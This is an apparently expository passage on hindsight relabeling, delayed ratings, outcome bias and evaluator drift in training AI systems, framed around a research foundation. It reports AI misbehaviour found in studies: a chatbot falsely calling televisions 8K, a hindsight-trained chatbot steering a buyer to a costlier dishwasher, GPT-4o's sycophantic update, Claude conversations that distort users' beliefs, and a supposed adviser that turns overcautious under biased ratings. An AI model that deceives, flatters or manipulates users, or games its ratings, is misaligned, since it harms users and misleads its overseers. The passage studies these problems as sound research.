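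Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this survivorship bias and show how it affects agents' behavior. With ordinary relabeling, a simulated car learned to run red lights. In another task, agents had a "freeze" action that moved them to a random place and held them there. They learned to use it every time, because relabeling turned wherever they landed into the goal.

The foundation would make the same mistake if it filed every finished grant by what it achieved. The vaccine folder would contain only projects that produced a vaccine, so a research strategy that fails nine times in ten would, judged by that folder, seem to succeed every time.

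Schramm and colleagues correct the bias by mixing in goals drawn at random, so that failures appear in the records too, and then reweighting. Suppose half of the jump records for goal 7 are relabeled, and all of these are successes. In the other half, the choice of goal had nothing to do with where the jump landed, so only one in ten is a success. Overall, 55% of the records are successes. The correct weights are the true rates divided by the rates in the records:

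weight of a success: 0.10 / 0.55 = 0.18

weight of a failure: 0.90 / 0.45 = 2

After weighting, successes again make up 10% of the total. In practice the true rate is unknown, so a second network has to learn where each action tends to lead.

In a simulated task where a robot throws a ball and wind interferes half the time, this correction raised the success rate from 55% to 75%. A physical robot whose path was sometimes blocked reached six of ten goals with the correction and four without it, which is too few trials to show much. The correction requires about 2.5 times as many network evaluations. Its proof assumes that the agent can see everything that affects what happens next. The throwing task violated this assumption, because the wind stayed the same throughout each attempt, but the correction still helped.

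Researchers had tried to fix the problem earlier. ARCHER, from 2018, weights relabeled and original goals differently. Blier and Ollivier's 2021 method avoids both relabeling and the bias, but its estimates are noisier.

### Which action deserves the credit?

A related method leaves the goal alone and uses the outcome to work out which actions helped to bring it about. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare how often the agent takes an action in general with how often it turns out to have taken that action when a particular result follows. By Bayes' rule,

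P(action | result) / P(action) = P(result | action) / P(result)

A ratio above 1 means the action made the result more likely, and a ratio below 1 means it made the result less likely. If the ratio is exactly 1, the action made no difference and gets neither credit nor blame.

Suppose the agent makes 100 attempts to get from 4 to 7, half by jumping and half by walking. All 50 walks arrive and so do about five of the jumps. Jumps make up 50% of attempts but only 5/55, or 9%, of arrivals, so the ratio for jumping is 0.18. For walking it is 1.82. The method multiplies the reward for each arrival by these ratios to estimate what each action is worth. With a reward of 1 for arriving, and ignoring the cost of time, the average values over all 100 attempts are

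jumping: 0.55 × 0.18 = 0.10

walking: 0.55 × 1.82 = 1.00

These are the true success rates. The 45 failed jumps lower the share of attempts that arrive, so lucky jumps don't make jumping look reliable the way they do with relabeling. The method can also learn about jumping from an attempt in which the agent walked.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on three small artificial tasks. In one, the agent's first choice determined whether it received 1 or −1 at the end, and random rewards came in between. A method that looked back from the final state was less sensitive to this noise than standard methods were. That method failed in another task, where the researchers hid which state the agent had reached, but a version that looked back from the total reward still beat the standard approach.

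The hard part is estimating the probabilities. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning them efficiently from limited data as an open question, and a foundation that waits ten years for results would have very little data. *RELACE* (2026) avoids training a separate network by using the language model that runs the agent. It computes how likely the model was to write a given action, first from what the agent knew at the time and then with the final result added to the prompt. It uses the change in probability as a measure of how much the action mattered, but the change reflects what the model associates with the result, which may differ from what caused it. The model's probabilities could also show the same hindsight bias as the Dutch doctors' estimates.

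### From positions to instructions

For a language model, the natural equivalent of a goal is an instruction. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a model answer reasoning problems. A fixed rule then rewrote each instruction to match the answer, based on whether the answer was correct, so a wrong answer became a good response to a different instruction. Across 12 sets of problems, the method beat two reinforcement learning methods by 11.2% and 32.6%. However, the rule works only where somebody already knows the right answer.

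*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) uses the word "hindsight" differently. Its method trains a model to continue texts that each contain a worse and a better answer to the same question, labelled "Bad" and "Good". After training, prompts to the model include the label "Good". People who compared its summaries with those of a model trained by RLHF preferred its summaries 45% of the time and the RLHF model's 31%, with the rest tied. The labels came from human raters who had seen only the answers, so the model learned from human judgments made without knowledge of the consequences.

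Later work applied relabeling to agents that take many steps. In *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o look for objects in a small simulated building. In one attempt, it failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way, so it wrote a plan for reaching the star and kept it as a note for later requests. Over 16 requests in each of ten buildings, its average reward was 80% higher than that of an agent without notes.

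These plans could be wrong because they describe things the agent never did. The researchers tested 40 of them, and 34 worked. The method was less useful when the agent had to gather information from simulated colleagues. With it, the agent sent about 1.6 fewer messages per question than it did without notes, but a simpler method, in which the agent wrote general advice to itself, gave more accurate answers.

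In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) left failed attempts unchanged and rewrote only the requests. For example, an agent asked to find a supplier below a certain price might compare seven and find only one close to the limit, slightly above it. The agent has failed, but its attempt is a good example of how to compare suppliers. Ding collected 3,000 failed attempts at tasks on websites. One language model wrote a new request for each attempt, and a second model had to agree that the attempt fulfilled it. This produced 2,144 accepted pairs. Human annotators checked 137 of them and considered 97.1% valid.

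Ding then trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on 200 new tasks. Training only on successful attempts gave a success rate of 17.8%, and adding the relabeled failures raised this to 26.5%. Pairing the failures with random requests gave 20.4%, so most of the gain came from matching each attempt with a request it fulfilled. Two further rounds used the newly trained model's own failures and added 1.4 and then 0.3 percentage points. The share of failures that could be relabeled also shrank as the model improved. All the models in these experiments are well behind current agents, which may benefit less.

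A collection of relabeled attempts can also make tasks look easier than they are. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) builds a store of advice from an agent's past attempts. Relabeling raised the share of successful examples from half to about two-thirds and improved success rates, but the researchers kept the remaining failures, partly to prevent overconfidence.

### A robot that kept picking up the tape

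Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) brought relabeling by language model back to robots in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*. They told a robot arm to put a green container in a bowl. At first the arm never succeeded, and it often picked up a roll of tape instead.

Like the method Turtel and colleagues used for forecasts, the standard training method here compares each attempt with the average of its group, which is eight attempts in the simulations. If all eight fail, none is better than average and the robot learns nothing. Xu and colleagues pick one of the failures and give its video to a vision-language model, which describes what the robot did as a new instruction, such as "put the tape in the bowl". The same model then scores all eight attempts against that instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for unclear cases.

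Scoring the whole group should also make a lucky success less misleading. If an action reaches the new goal only one time in ten, most of the other attempts that used it will count as failures. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) combines relabeling and checking in a similar way for agents that follow directions, but its new instructions describe the whole route instead of only the end point.

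After 160 attempts on the physical robot, the success rate rose from 0% to 56% with relabeling, compared with 22% without it. In simulation, relabeling needed about a fifth as many attempts to match the standard method's best performance. Rewording the original instruction or assigning random rewards to failed groups helped very little. In a simulated task of closing a microwave, the trained robot succeeded 94% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups and repeated the training, the robot never succeeded. So the robot benefited from accurate descriptions of what it had done, not just from more varied data.

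The robot produced these attempts while following a different instruction, so they need the same kind of reweighting as other old attempts, with a probability ratio for each step. The exact correction, from *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), multiplies these ratios together, but the product was typically about two trillionths, which made the correction useless. Xu and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current step, which is slightly biased but much more stable.

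### What only a verdict can add

A relabeled record shows which goal an attempt would have met, but not whether the original goal or the actual result was worth having. In the original method, a simple rule computes the label by checking whether the object is close enough to the goal. Ding and Xu use language models instead, but the models only check whether the new instruction fits what happened.

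If an agent deleted a customer's files while trying to organise them, hindsight relabeling would turn the record into a successful example of deleting files. Ding requires the new requests to sound natural and match the record, but does not require them to be requests that anyone should make.

Relabeling can still reduce the number of verdicts that the foundation needs, because learning how to get a result is separate from deciding how much the result matters. Suppose the foundation's records show what different kinds of proposal usually lead to. The panel then only has to rate the results. On a scale from 0 to 9, it gives a working vaccine 9, a cheap diagnostic test 6, and research papers with no further benefit 2. Proposals like A lead to a vaccine 20% of the time, a diagnostic test 30% of the time and only papers 50% of the time. Proposals like B lead to a diagnostic test 60% of the time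 and only papers 40% of the time. Their expected ratings are

A: 0.2 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.6

B: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4

With just three ratings, the foundation can compare A, B and any other proposal that leads to some mix of these results. But if the panel had given the diagnostic test 7 instead of 6, B would have won by 5.0 to 4.9. More relabeled records would not help decide whether 6 or 7 is right.

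The percentages also have to come from all the records, including the failures. If survivorship bias raised A's apparent chance of producing a vaccine from 20% to 40% and lowered its apparent chance of producing only papers to 30%, A's expected rating would rise to 6.0.

A foundation would struggle to collect enough records. Andrychowicz and colleagues' training schedule for the robot arm included at least 160,000 simulated attempts, and a foundation making 100 grants a year would need 1,600 years to collect that many records. Xu and colleagues needed only 160 attempts, but their model had already learned from large amounts of robot data and from 180 human demonstrations of related tasks. Their robot's attempts also ended as soon as it stopped moving, while a grant's record can't be relabeled with its final result until that result exists, so the foundation would still have to wait ten years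 for many of its examples.

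## What happens when people rate an AI's advice after seeing the results?

People who ask an AI what to buy or how to word a message often learn within hours or days how the advice worked out. They can rate it then instead of at the end of the conversation. These later ratings are often lower and sometimes more accurate, but knowing the result can also make them less fair.

### A television that isn't 8K

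Liang and colleagues use an online shop's chatbot to explain the problem with immediate ratings. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture), but none of the three on sale has it. Only the chatbot can see the specifications. If it is honest, the customer leaves without a television. A model the researchers trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two of the televisions were 8K.

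The researchers use a number called *utility* to measure how well the customer does. It is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys an item without the feature she needs. If the item has the feature, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price she paid, so the best possible score is 1.

A customer who rates the chatbot on the spot has to predict her utility. Let b be the probability that she gives, after the conversation, to the television being 8K. If she also thinks it is the cheapest suitable one, her *foresight value* is

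F = b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1)

If the chatbot's false claim raises b to 0.95, then F = 0.90. She would expect 0 from leaving empty-handed, so training on her rating favours the false claim. The *hindsight value* replaces her belief with p, the probability that the television really is 8K:

H = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1)

Here p = 0, so buying the television is worth −1 whatever the chatbot said about it. In general, both definitions average the customer's utility over possible states of the world, but foresight value weights those states by what she believes after the conversation.

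Collecting ratings from customers who have lived with the wrong television would be slow, and misleading them into buying it would be unethical. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) therefore uses a language model to simulate what happens after the purchase, and shows the result to the rater. The simulator must have no access to the conversation, so that nothing the chatbot says can change p. It doesn't have to be accurate. If it wrongly gives the television a 20% chance of being 8K, H is −0.6, and the false claim still does worse than honesty.

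Larger errors in the simulator can still cause harm. If it put p at 0.6, H would be 0.2, and training would favour selling that television, even if a false claim closed the sale. The chatbot's claims can't improve the simulated outcome of a purchase, but it can learn to steer customers towards whatever the simulator overrates.

During training, a language model with 70 billion parameters also played the customer and the rater. For each task, it made 10,000 comparisons between conversations in two shops, picking the better service each time. The researchers gave ten scenarios to both the model and 30 people, and the model's choice matched the majority's in all ten.

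A chatbot built on Llama-2-7B, a small model, and trained on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. When it was trained on ratings given after simulated outcomes, its average rating was 0.41 but utility rose to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7B itself simulated the outcomes, which it did less accurately.

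The simulated customers learned only about the item they had bought, which allowed another kind of deception. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Both options had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only A was suitable, so the customer bought A, for a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. She would learn nothing about B afterwards, just as the foundation's panel would learn nothing about project B.

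### How much of the future does the rater need to see?

A customer can check a television's resolution as soon as she switches it on, but other consequences take longer. Suppose the rater sees N steps of what follows the advice, where a step might be a day or a year. Each step brings a reward between r_min and r_max, and each counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a number below 1. Liang and colleagues prove that when a rater compares two ways of giving advice, leaving out the later steps can change the difference in utility by at most

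γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

This is the most that the unseen steps could add up to. With γ = 0.9 and rewards that range from 0 to 1, the total rewards from two ways of giving advice can differ by at most 10. The error can be at most 9 at N = 0, about 1.09 at N = 20 and 0.046 at N = 50.

The necessary wait depends heavily on γ. Suppose the foundation counts each year's benefits as 97% of the previous year's (γ = 0.97). Ten years of results could then miss 0.97¹¹, or 72%, of the largest possible difference. This worst case requires two projects that look identical for ten years and then diverge completely, but a vaccine that reaches patients in year 12 would come fairly close. The bound also assumes that the rater's preferences stay fixed, which becomes less likely the longer the wait.

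### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used a version trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) and ten used a version trained with simulated hindsight (RLHS). Participants asked the model about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

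| Average result | RLHF version | RLHS version |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Shoppers liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. Those who used the RLHF version would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. Immediate ratings were correlated with utility for the RLHS version, but not significantly for the RLHF version. Immediate ratings therefore seem most reliable when the chatbot is already honest and developers need them least.

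The benefit also extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

The differences in hindsight rating, utility and regret are too large to be chance, but the study tested an easy kind of hindsight. The median participant finished in less than five minutes, and the purchases were imaginary. More importantly, the products' features were already fixed when the chatbot described them, so anyone with the specifications could have caught a false claim immediately.

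The foundation's problem is harder because when its adviser recommends project A, nobody knows whether the vaccine will work. The shopping study is good evidence that ratings improve when raters learn facts that the adviser concealed, but much weaker evidence about ratings that also reflect luck.

### Two days later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies ratings given before and after a real delay. It introduces BITE, a browser extension that asks users to rate a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini soon after it happens. If a user later opens a related email, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, BITE shows the conversation again and asks for a second rating.

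Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, with an average gap of 44 hours. Trust ratings fell in 32 cases and rose in eight (p = 0.045). Accuracy ratings fell in 20 cases and rose in three, while relevance ratings fell in 36 and rose in 18.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.068), which suggests the changes came from only a few people. The researchers also tested five qualities. If none of them had changed and the tests were independent, there would be a 23% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

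The participants' explanations are more informative. Relying on ChatGPT, one confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. Another followed a recipe that had looked fine but turned out to be confusing and made less food than expected. But one participant raised his ratings of an answer about a school project after reading several papers on the subject.

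A related email doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice or that it worked. Most of the conversations were about homework. No comparison group gave a second rating without a related event, so some ratings may have fallen just because first impressions faded. The researchers say they can't fully separate better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight bias.

### Thumbs up, then regret

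Companies have far more ratings than this, but they seldom have two ratings of the same conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could give users false beliefs, replace their values, or lead them to act against those values. A language model labelled over 500,000 conversations for the risk of these harms. Users had given each conversation a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They gave a thumbs up more often than average when the risk of any of these harms was moderate or severe.

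The researchers also looked for signs in conversations that the harm had actually happened. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The share of thumbs up was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own, but it was still above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

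These are different conversations, so they don't show the same users changing their minds. The labels also relied partly on expressions of regret, and people who regret sending a message can be expected to give a thumbs down. Anthropic adds that users who leave feedback may not be typical, and that they tend to flag unusually good or bad conversations.

The result for false beliefs is more useful. Waiting improves a rating only if the rater has since learned what went wrong, and someone who still believes a conspiracy theory hasn't. An adviser that misleads someone can therefore do as well on late ratings as on early ones if the person is still misled when they give the later rating.

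Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would discourage answers that take over the user's judgment. They wrote 360 conversations designed to draw such answers from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the replies that the reward model scored highest. These took over the user's judgment about as often as replies in the full pool. The reward model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, neither made the problem much worse nor corrected it. The researchers suggest training on users' long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users periodically.

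In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it.

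In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The update changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than a same-day thumbs up, but the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs also seemed satisfied.

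### How results distort ratings

Knowing the result can also cause raters to make mistakes. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students had all the relevant information that the doctor had. They rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

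Students rated decisions 0.70 higher when they ended well, across seven pairs of cases that differed only in their endings. Each student rated both versions of every case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the difference.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* by giving each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. On average, people rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure.

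Telling raters to ignore the result may not be enough. In the newer study, 44 participants said the outcome shouldn't count, but those who had read about a success still gave an average rating of 1.71, while those who had read about a failure gave 0.96. Most of the other participants thought the outcome *should* count. In 1988, seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked had said it shouldn't. Organisers therefore can't assume that raters share their idea of a good decision.

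A rating can also depend on what the rejected option would have led to. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 40 students judged a man's choice between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, on a scale from −30 to 30. When he gambled, they rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, although a roulette wheel alone determined the result. When he took the $200, they rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, if another funder had paid for project B and it had succeeded, a panel might think less of the decision to fund A, even if B's success was pure luck.

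Hindsight bias distorts people's estimates of how likely an outcome was. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 demonstration by Fischhoff in which people read about a situation and learned how it had ended. They then estimated the probability that people who didn't know the ending would give to that outcome. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities such people actually gave.

This can make a sensible decision look like a blunder. Suppose a treatment is worthwhile if the risk of a bad result is below 20%. The treatment looks reasonable at the Dutch doctors' estimate of 15%, but it looks like a mistake at the 32% they gave after reading that the case ended badly. Training on ratings like these would punish an adviser for bad luck as if it had ignored an obvious warning. The adviser could respond by advising against anything risky or by adding excessive warnings to every recommendation.

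### Rating the result or the decision

How much outcome bias matters for training depends on the question raters answer. Suppose a bold project has a 20% chance of a benefit worth 30, and a safe project has a 90% chance of a benefit worth 5. Their average benefits are 6 and 4.5, so a foundation that wants the most benefit should choose the bold one.

If raters score the *result* in proportion to its benefit, they give 30, 5 or 0. Luck has a large effect on each score, but the averages are still 6 and 4.5, so training on enough cases will favour the bold project. Baron and Hershey accept this use of outcomes, and compare it to drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck to learn how many are red. The shoppers who learned whether their television was 8K were also mainly rating a result.

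Now suppose raters score the *decision*, and outcome bias leads them to give 8 after any success and 4 after any failure. The average scores are

bold project: 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.8

safe project: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6

Training would now favour the safe project, and more cases wouldn't correct this. A thumbs up or thumbs down given after the result has the same flaw, because a modest success counts as much as an enormous one.

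For training, it is usually better to ask raters how good the result was. This requires many comparable cases, though, and the ratings are weak evidence about any single decision. To find out whether its adviser was careless in recommending A, the foundation has to ask raters to judge the decision itself.

### Keeping luck out of the rating

If the organisers have saved the original record, raters can check what the adviser knew instead of guessing, and so judge the decision more fairly. For the foundation, the record would include both proposals, any other evidence the adviser had, its reasoning and the probabilities it stated. But a full record isn't enough by itself to prevent outcome bias, since Baron and Hershey's students had all the relevant information and still showed it.

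The order in which raters see information may affect their ratings. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues, in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before the rating reduced outcome bias. The foundation could go further by having its panel read the original record and commit to a score for the decision before learning what happened.

A stronger remedy is to keep some raters from learning the outcome. Comparing their ratings with those of informed raters shows how large the bias is. In the Dutch doctors' abdominal pain case, this comparison shows that most of the distortion came from bad outcomes. After ten years, however, experts in the field will probably know whether project A's vaccine worked, and a language model used as a rater may have been trained on text that reports the result.

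Hiding everything that happened later would also remove the main benefit of hindsight. Somebody who reads only the conversation about the television will probably believe the chatbot, just as the customer did. Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are fair evidence when the decision-maker knew things the judge doesn't, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. If an adviser's projects keep failing, its records may be incomplete.

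A compromise is to tell these raters about facts that were already true when the adviser spoke, but not about chance events that came afterwards. They would learn that the television wasn't 8K, but not that an otherwise sound project lost its lead scientist in an accident.

Some cases are harder to classify. A vaccine's unexpected side effect was in a sense a fact about the vaccine all along, even if no test at the time could have revealed it. Somebody has to decide whether the adviser could have found out. If that person knows how the trial ended, hindsight bias can affect what they decide to show the raters.

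Averaging over many cases reduces the effect of luck, but it can take a lot of them. In Aiyer and colleagues' study, a success was worth about 1.1 points more than a failure. If half of an adviser's recommendations succeed, this alone gives its ratings a standard deviation of 0.55. Suppose the foundation compares two advisers whose decisions differ in quality by 0.1 points. For that difference to reach two standard errors, the number of cases it needs for each adviser is

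2 × 0.55² × (2 / 0.1)² = 242

At 100 grants a year, one adviser would need nearly two and a half years to make that many recommendations, and the foundation would then have to wait for the results. Averaging wouldn't remove the bias towards safe projects, so the foundation would also need raters who don't know how the projects turned out, or scores that reflect how much benefit each project produced.

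## What if the judges' standards change before the verdict?

*Evaluator drift* is a change over time in the evaluators' standards, membership or tools, apart from any new evidence about the case. The foundation is waiting ten years for news about the vaccine, so it needs a way to tell how much of any change in the verdict comes from that news and how much from drift.

### Two parts of a changed verdict

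Suppose a panel rates the adviser's recommendation, x, in 2026. Call its rating V₁(x | I₁), where I₁ is the information available at the time. Ten years later a new panel gives the rating V₂(x | I₂), knowing everything that has come to light since. The difference has two parts:

V₂(x | I₂) − V₁(x | I₁) = [V₂(x | I₂) − V₂(x | I₁)] + [V₂(x | I₁) − V₁(x | I₁)]

The first bracket compares the later judges' views with and without the new evidence, so it measures the effect of that evidence, which is the reason to wait. The second bracket compares the later and earlier judges' views on the same old evidence, so it measures drift in their standards.

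Suppose the 2026 panel rates a project 7 out of 9 and the 2036 panel rates it 4. If the later judges would have given it 6 on the original record alone, new evidence accounts for 4 − 6 = −2 points and drift in standards for 6 − 7 = −1. If they would have given it 4.5, evidence accounts for only −0.5 and drift for −2.5. The rating falls by three points either way, but in the second case the project's results explain little of the fall.

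One could also ask how the 2026 judges would have reacted to the 2036 evidence. This can give a different split between evidence and drift, because the two panels may react differently to the same news. If the 2026 panel would have taken off only one point for the vaccine's failure, evidence accounts for −1 and drift for −2. Nobody can show the 2036 evidence to the 2026 panel, but the foundation could show it to a 2026 AI judge if it had kept a working copy.

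### Regrading a fixed set of cases

V₂(x | I₁) is the difficult number to get, because hindsight bias affects experts who already know whether the vaccine worked. The foundation can instead estimate the average drift from a larger set of old cases, preferably ones whose results the new judges don't know.

School testing programmes already do something similar. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests American pupils, has current scorers regrade answers from earlier years, which it calls trend scoring. In 2020, scorers regraded 1,000 answers from 2012 to each of three reading questions for nine-year-olds. Their scores exactly matched the originals 77%, 93% and 83% of the time, according to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*. These percentages don't show whether scoring became stricter or more lenient. If the other 23%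 of scores on the first question moved up and down equally, the average stayed the same, but if they all dropped by one point, it fell by 0.23 points.

The foundation could save the complete records of 100 recommendations from 2026, along with the panel's ratings. In 2036, some judges would rate the records alone and others would rate them with the results attached. Suppose the average rating is 5.8 in 2026, 5.1 from the 2036 judges who see only the records, and 4.6 from those who also see the results. Drift is the difference between the first two averages, −0.7, and the effect of the new evidence is the difference between the last two, −0.5. If the changes on individual cases have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the drift estimate is 0.15 with 100 cases and 0.34 with 20, so 20 cases would be just about enough to detect a drift of this size.

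The choice of cases to regrade can make standards appear to drift when they haven't. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an extreme example in which every regraded answer has an even chance of getting 1 or 2, whatever its first score. If half the chosen answers originally scored 2 and the rest scored 1, the expected average stays the same. If 90% originally scored 2, it falls by 0.4, and if 20% did, it rises by 0.3.

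One solution is to compare the later scores with a second set of scores from the original occasion. Suppose the foundation regrades proposals that one judge gave 8 in 2026, and later judges give them 6.2 on average. That looks like a drift of −1.8. But if a second judge in 2026 had already given the same proposals 6.9 on average, the drift is only −0.7, and the other 1.1 points come from the first judge's generosity towards those proposals.

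The experiment closest to the foundation's situation is *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025). 63 researchers at Duke University rated AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher also rated the same human-written idea in both rounds, without being told it would reappear. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10. Between the rounds, the experimenters tuned their system to the first ratings, and the ideas it then selected scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. With each researcher's change on the repeated idea subtracted, the later ideas scored 0.16 points lower than the earlier ones.

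The title overstates the evidence. The rise of 0.44 could be chance (p = 0.12), and after the correction the data are still compatible with a real gain of up to 0.45 points. The experiment does show how noisy a single rating is. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed, so the foundation can't measure one panel member's drift by having her regrade one proposal.

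Regrading against last year's scores can also hide slow drift. If standards fall by 0.1 points a year and the standard error is 0.15, no single comparison will reveal much, but after ten years standards will have fallen by a point. The foundation should therefore keep comparing against the 2026 set. This will show how far standards have moved but not why, and the adviser itself could be the cause.

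### Criteria that form during grading

Standards can change within an afternoon. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *criteria drift*, based on a study in which nine software practitioners graded a language model's outputs. The model had to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough for most of the entries to be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

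*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes the same pattern and raises the question of how much of it is a real change in standards and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people saw. The difference matters for the foundation because a panel member who learns from 30 files what a funded project can realistically achieve has probably become a better judge, while one who marks a project down after just reading three brilliant ones has not.

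A panel that grades its files in date order will apply rough criteria to the adviser's early recommendations and more developed criteria to its later ones, so the adviser will seem to have got better or worse. Panel members can avoid this by grading a practice batch, settling their criteria and then grading the real files in random order. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, includes an item for developers to state whether they changed the criteria after tuning an AI judge.

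### New members and tired ones

Replacing panel members changes verdicts even if the newcomers come from the same community. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), an analysis of 36,464 submissions to a machine learning conference, one reviewer's rating correlated with the average of the other two at only 0.20. Suppose that experts' ratings of any one grant have a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between the averages of two separate nine-member panels then has a standard deviation of

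√(2 × 2² / 9) = 0.94

Project A could easily gain or lose a point this way, even if no one's standards change. Over many grants these differences cancel out, unless the foundation starts inviting a different kind of expert.

Training can keep judges' average scores steady. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) includes data on four sets of American school essays, each scored by two trained people whose averages differed by 1% of the scale or less. But essay scorers follow a detailed guide, and nobody has written one for judging the long-term value of vaccine research.

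Fatigue affects judgment over hours instead of years. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The paper is about systems that decide whether to answer a question themselves or pass it to a human expert. Such systems usually assume that the expert is always equally reliable, but the paper's system accounts for how the expert's accuracy tends to change over a session and whether the expert was right on recent cases.

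The researchers tested the new system mainly with simulated experts. One copied the accuracy of a real person who labelled images well at first and then got much worse. With this simulated expert, the combined accuracy of system and expert was 93.7%, compared with 90.4% for a system that did not account for time. Replaying the real person's 200 answers gave a similar gain. The new system also did better in a chest X-ray task, but the researchers had exaggerated the expert's fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

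Late feedback lowered accuracy only slightly, by 0.2 points when the system learned only every ten images whether the expert had been right. With no feedback at all, accuracy fell by less than 0.4 points. Most of the benefit came from the pattern of fatigue the system had learned in training. Feedback mattered more when the expert became unreliable in an unexpected way.

Tracking whether an expert is getting worse requires knowing when the expert is wrong. This approach would therefore help the foundation with questions such as whether a vaccine entered a trial, but not with judging the merits of project A.

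### When the judge is a model

Developers replace AI judges far more often than foundations replace panels. Three groups measured the effects in 2026 by giving old and new versions of a judge the same material. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models on 977 Brazilian practice essays. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) used proposals for machine learning research, and Guo used conference papers still under review. The table shows some of the largest changes.

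| Old and new judge | Material | Effect of the change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | Essays | 133 points harsher out of 1,000 | Sunkavalli |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | Essays | 125 points more lenient out of 1,000 | Sunkavalli |
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | Proposals | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | Zhang and Yang |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Proposals | 0.73 standard deviations harsher | Zhang and Yang |
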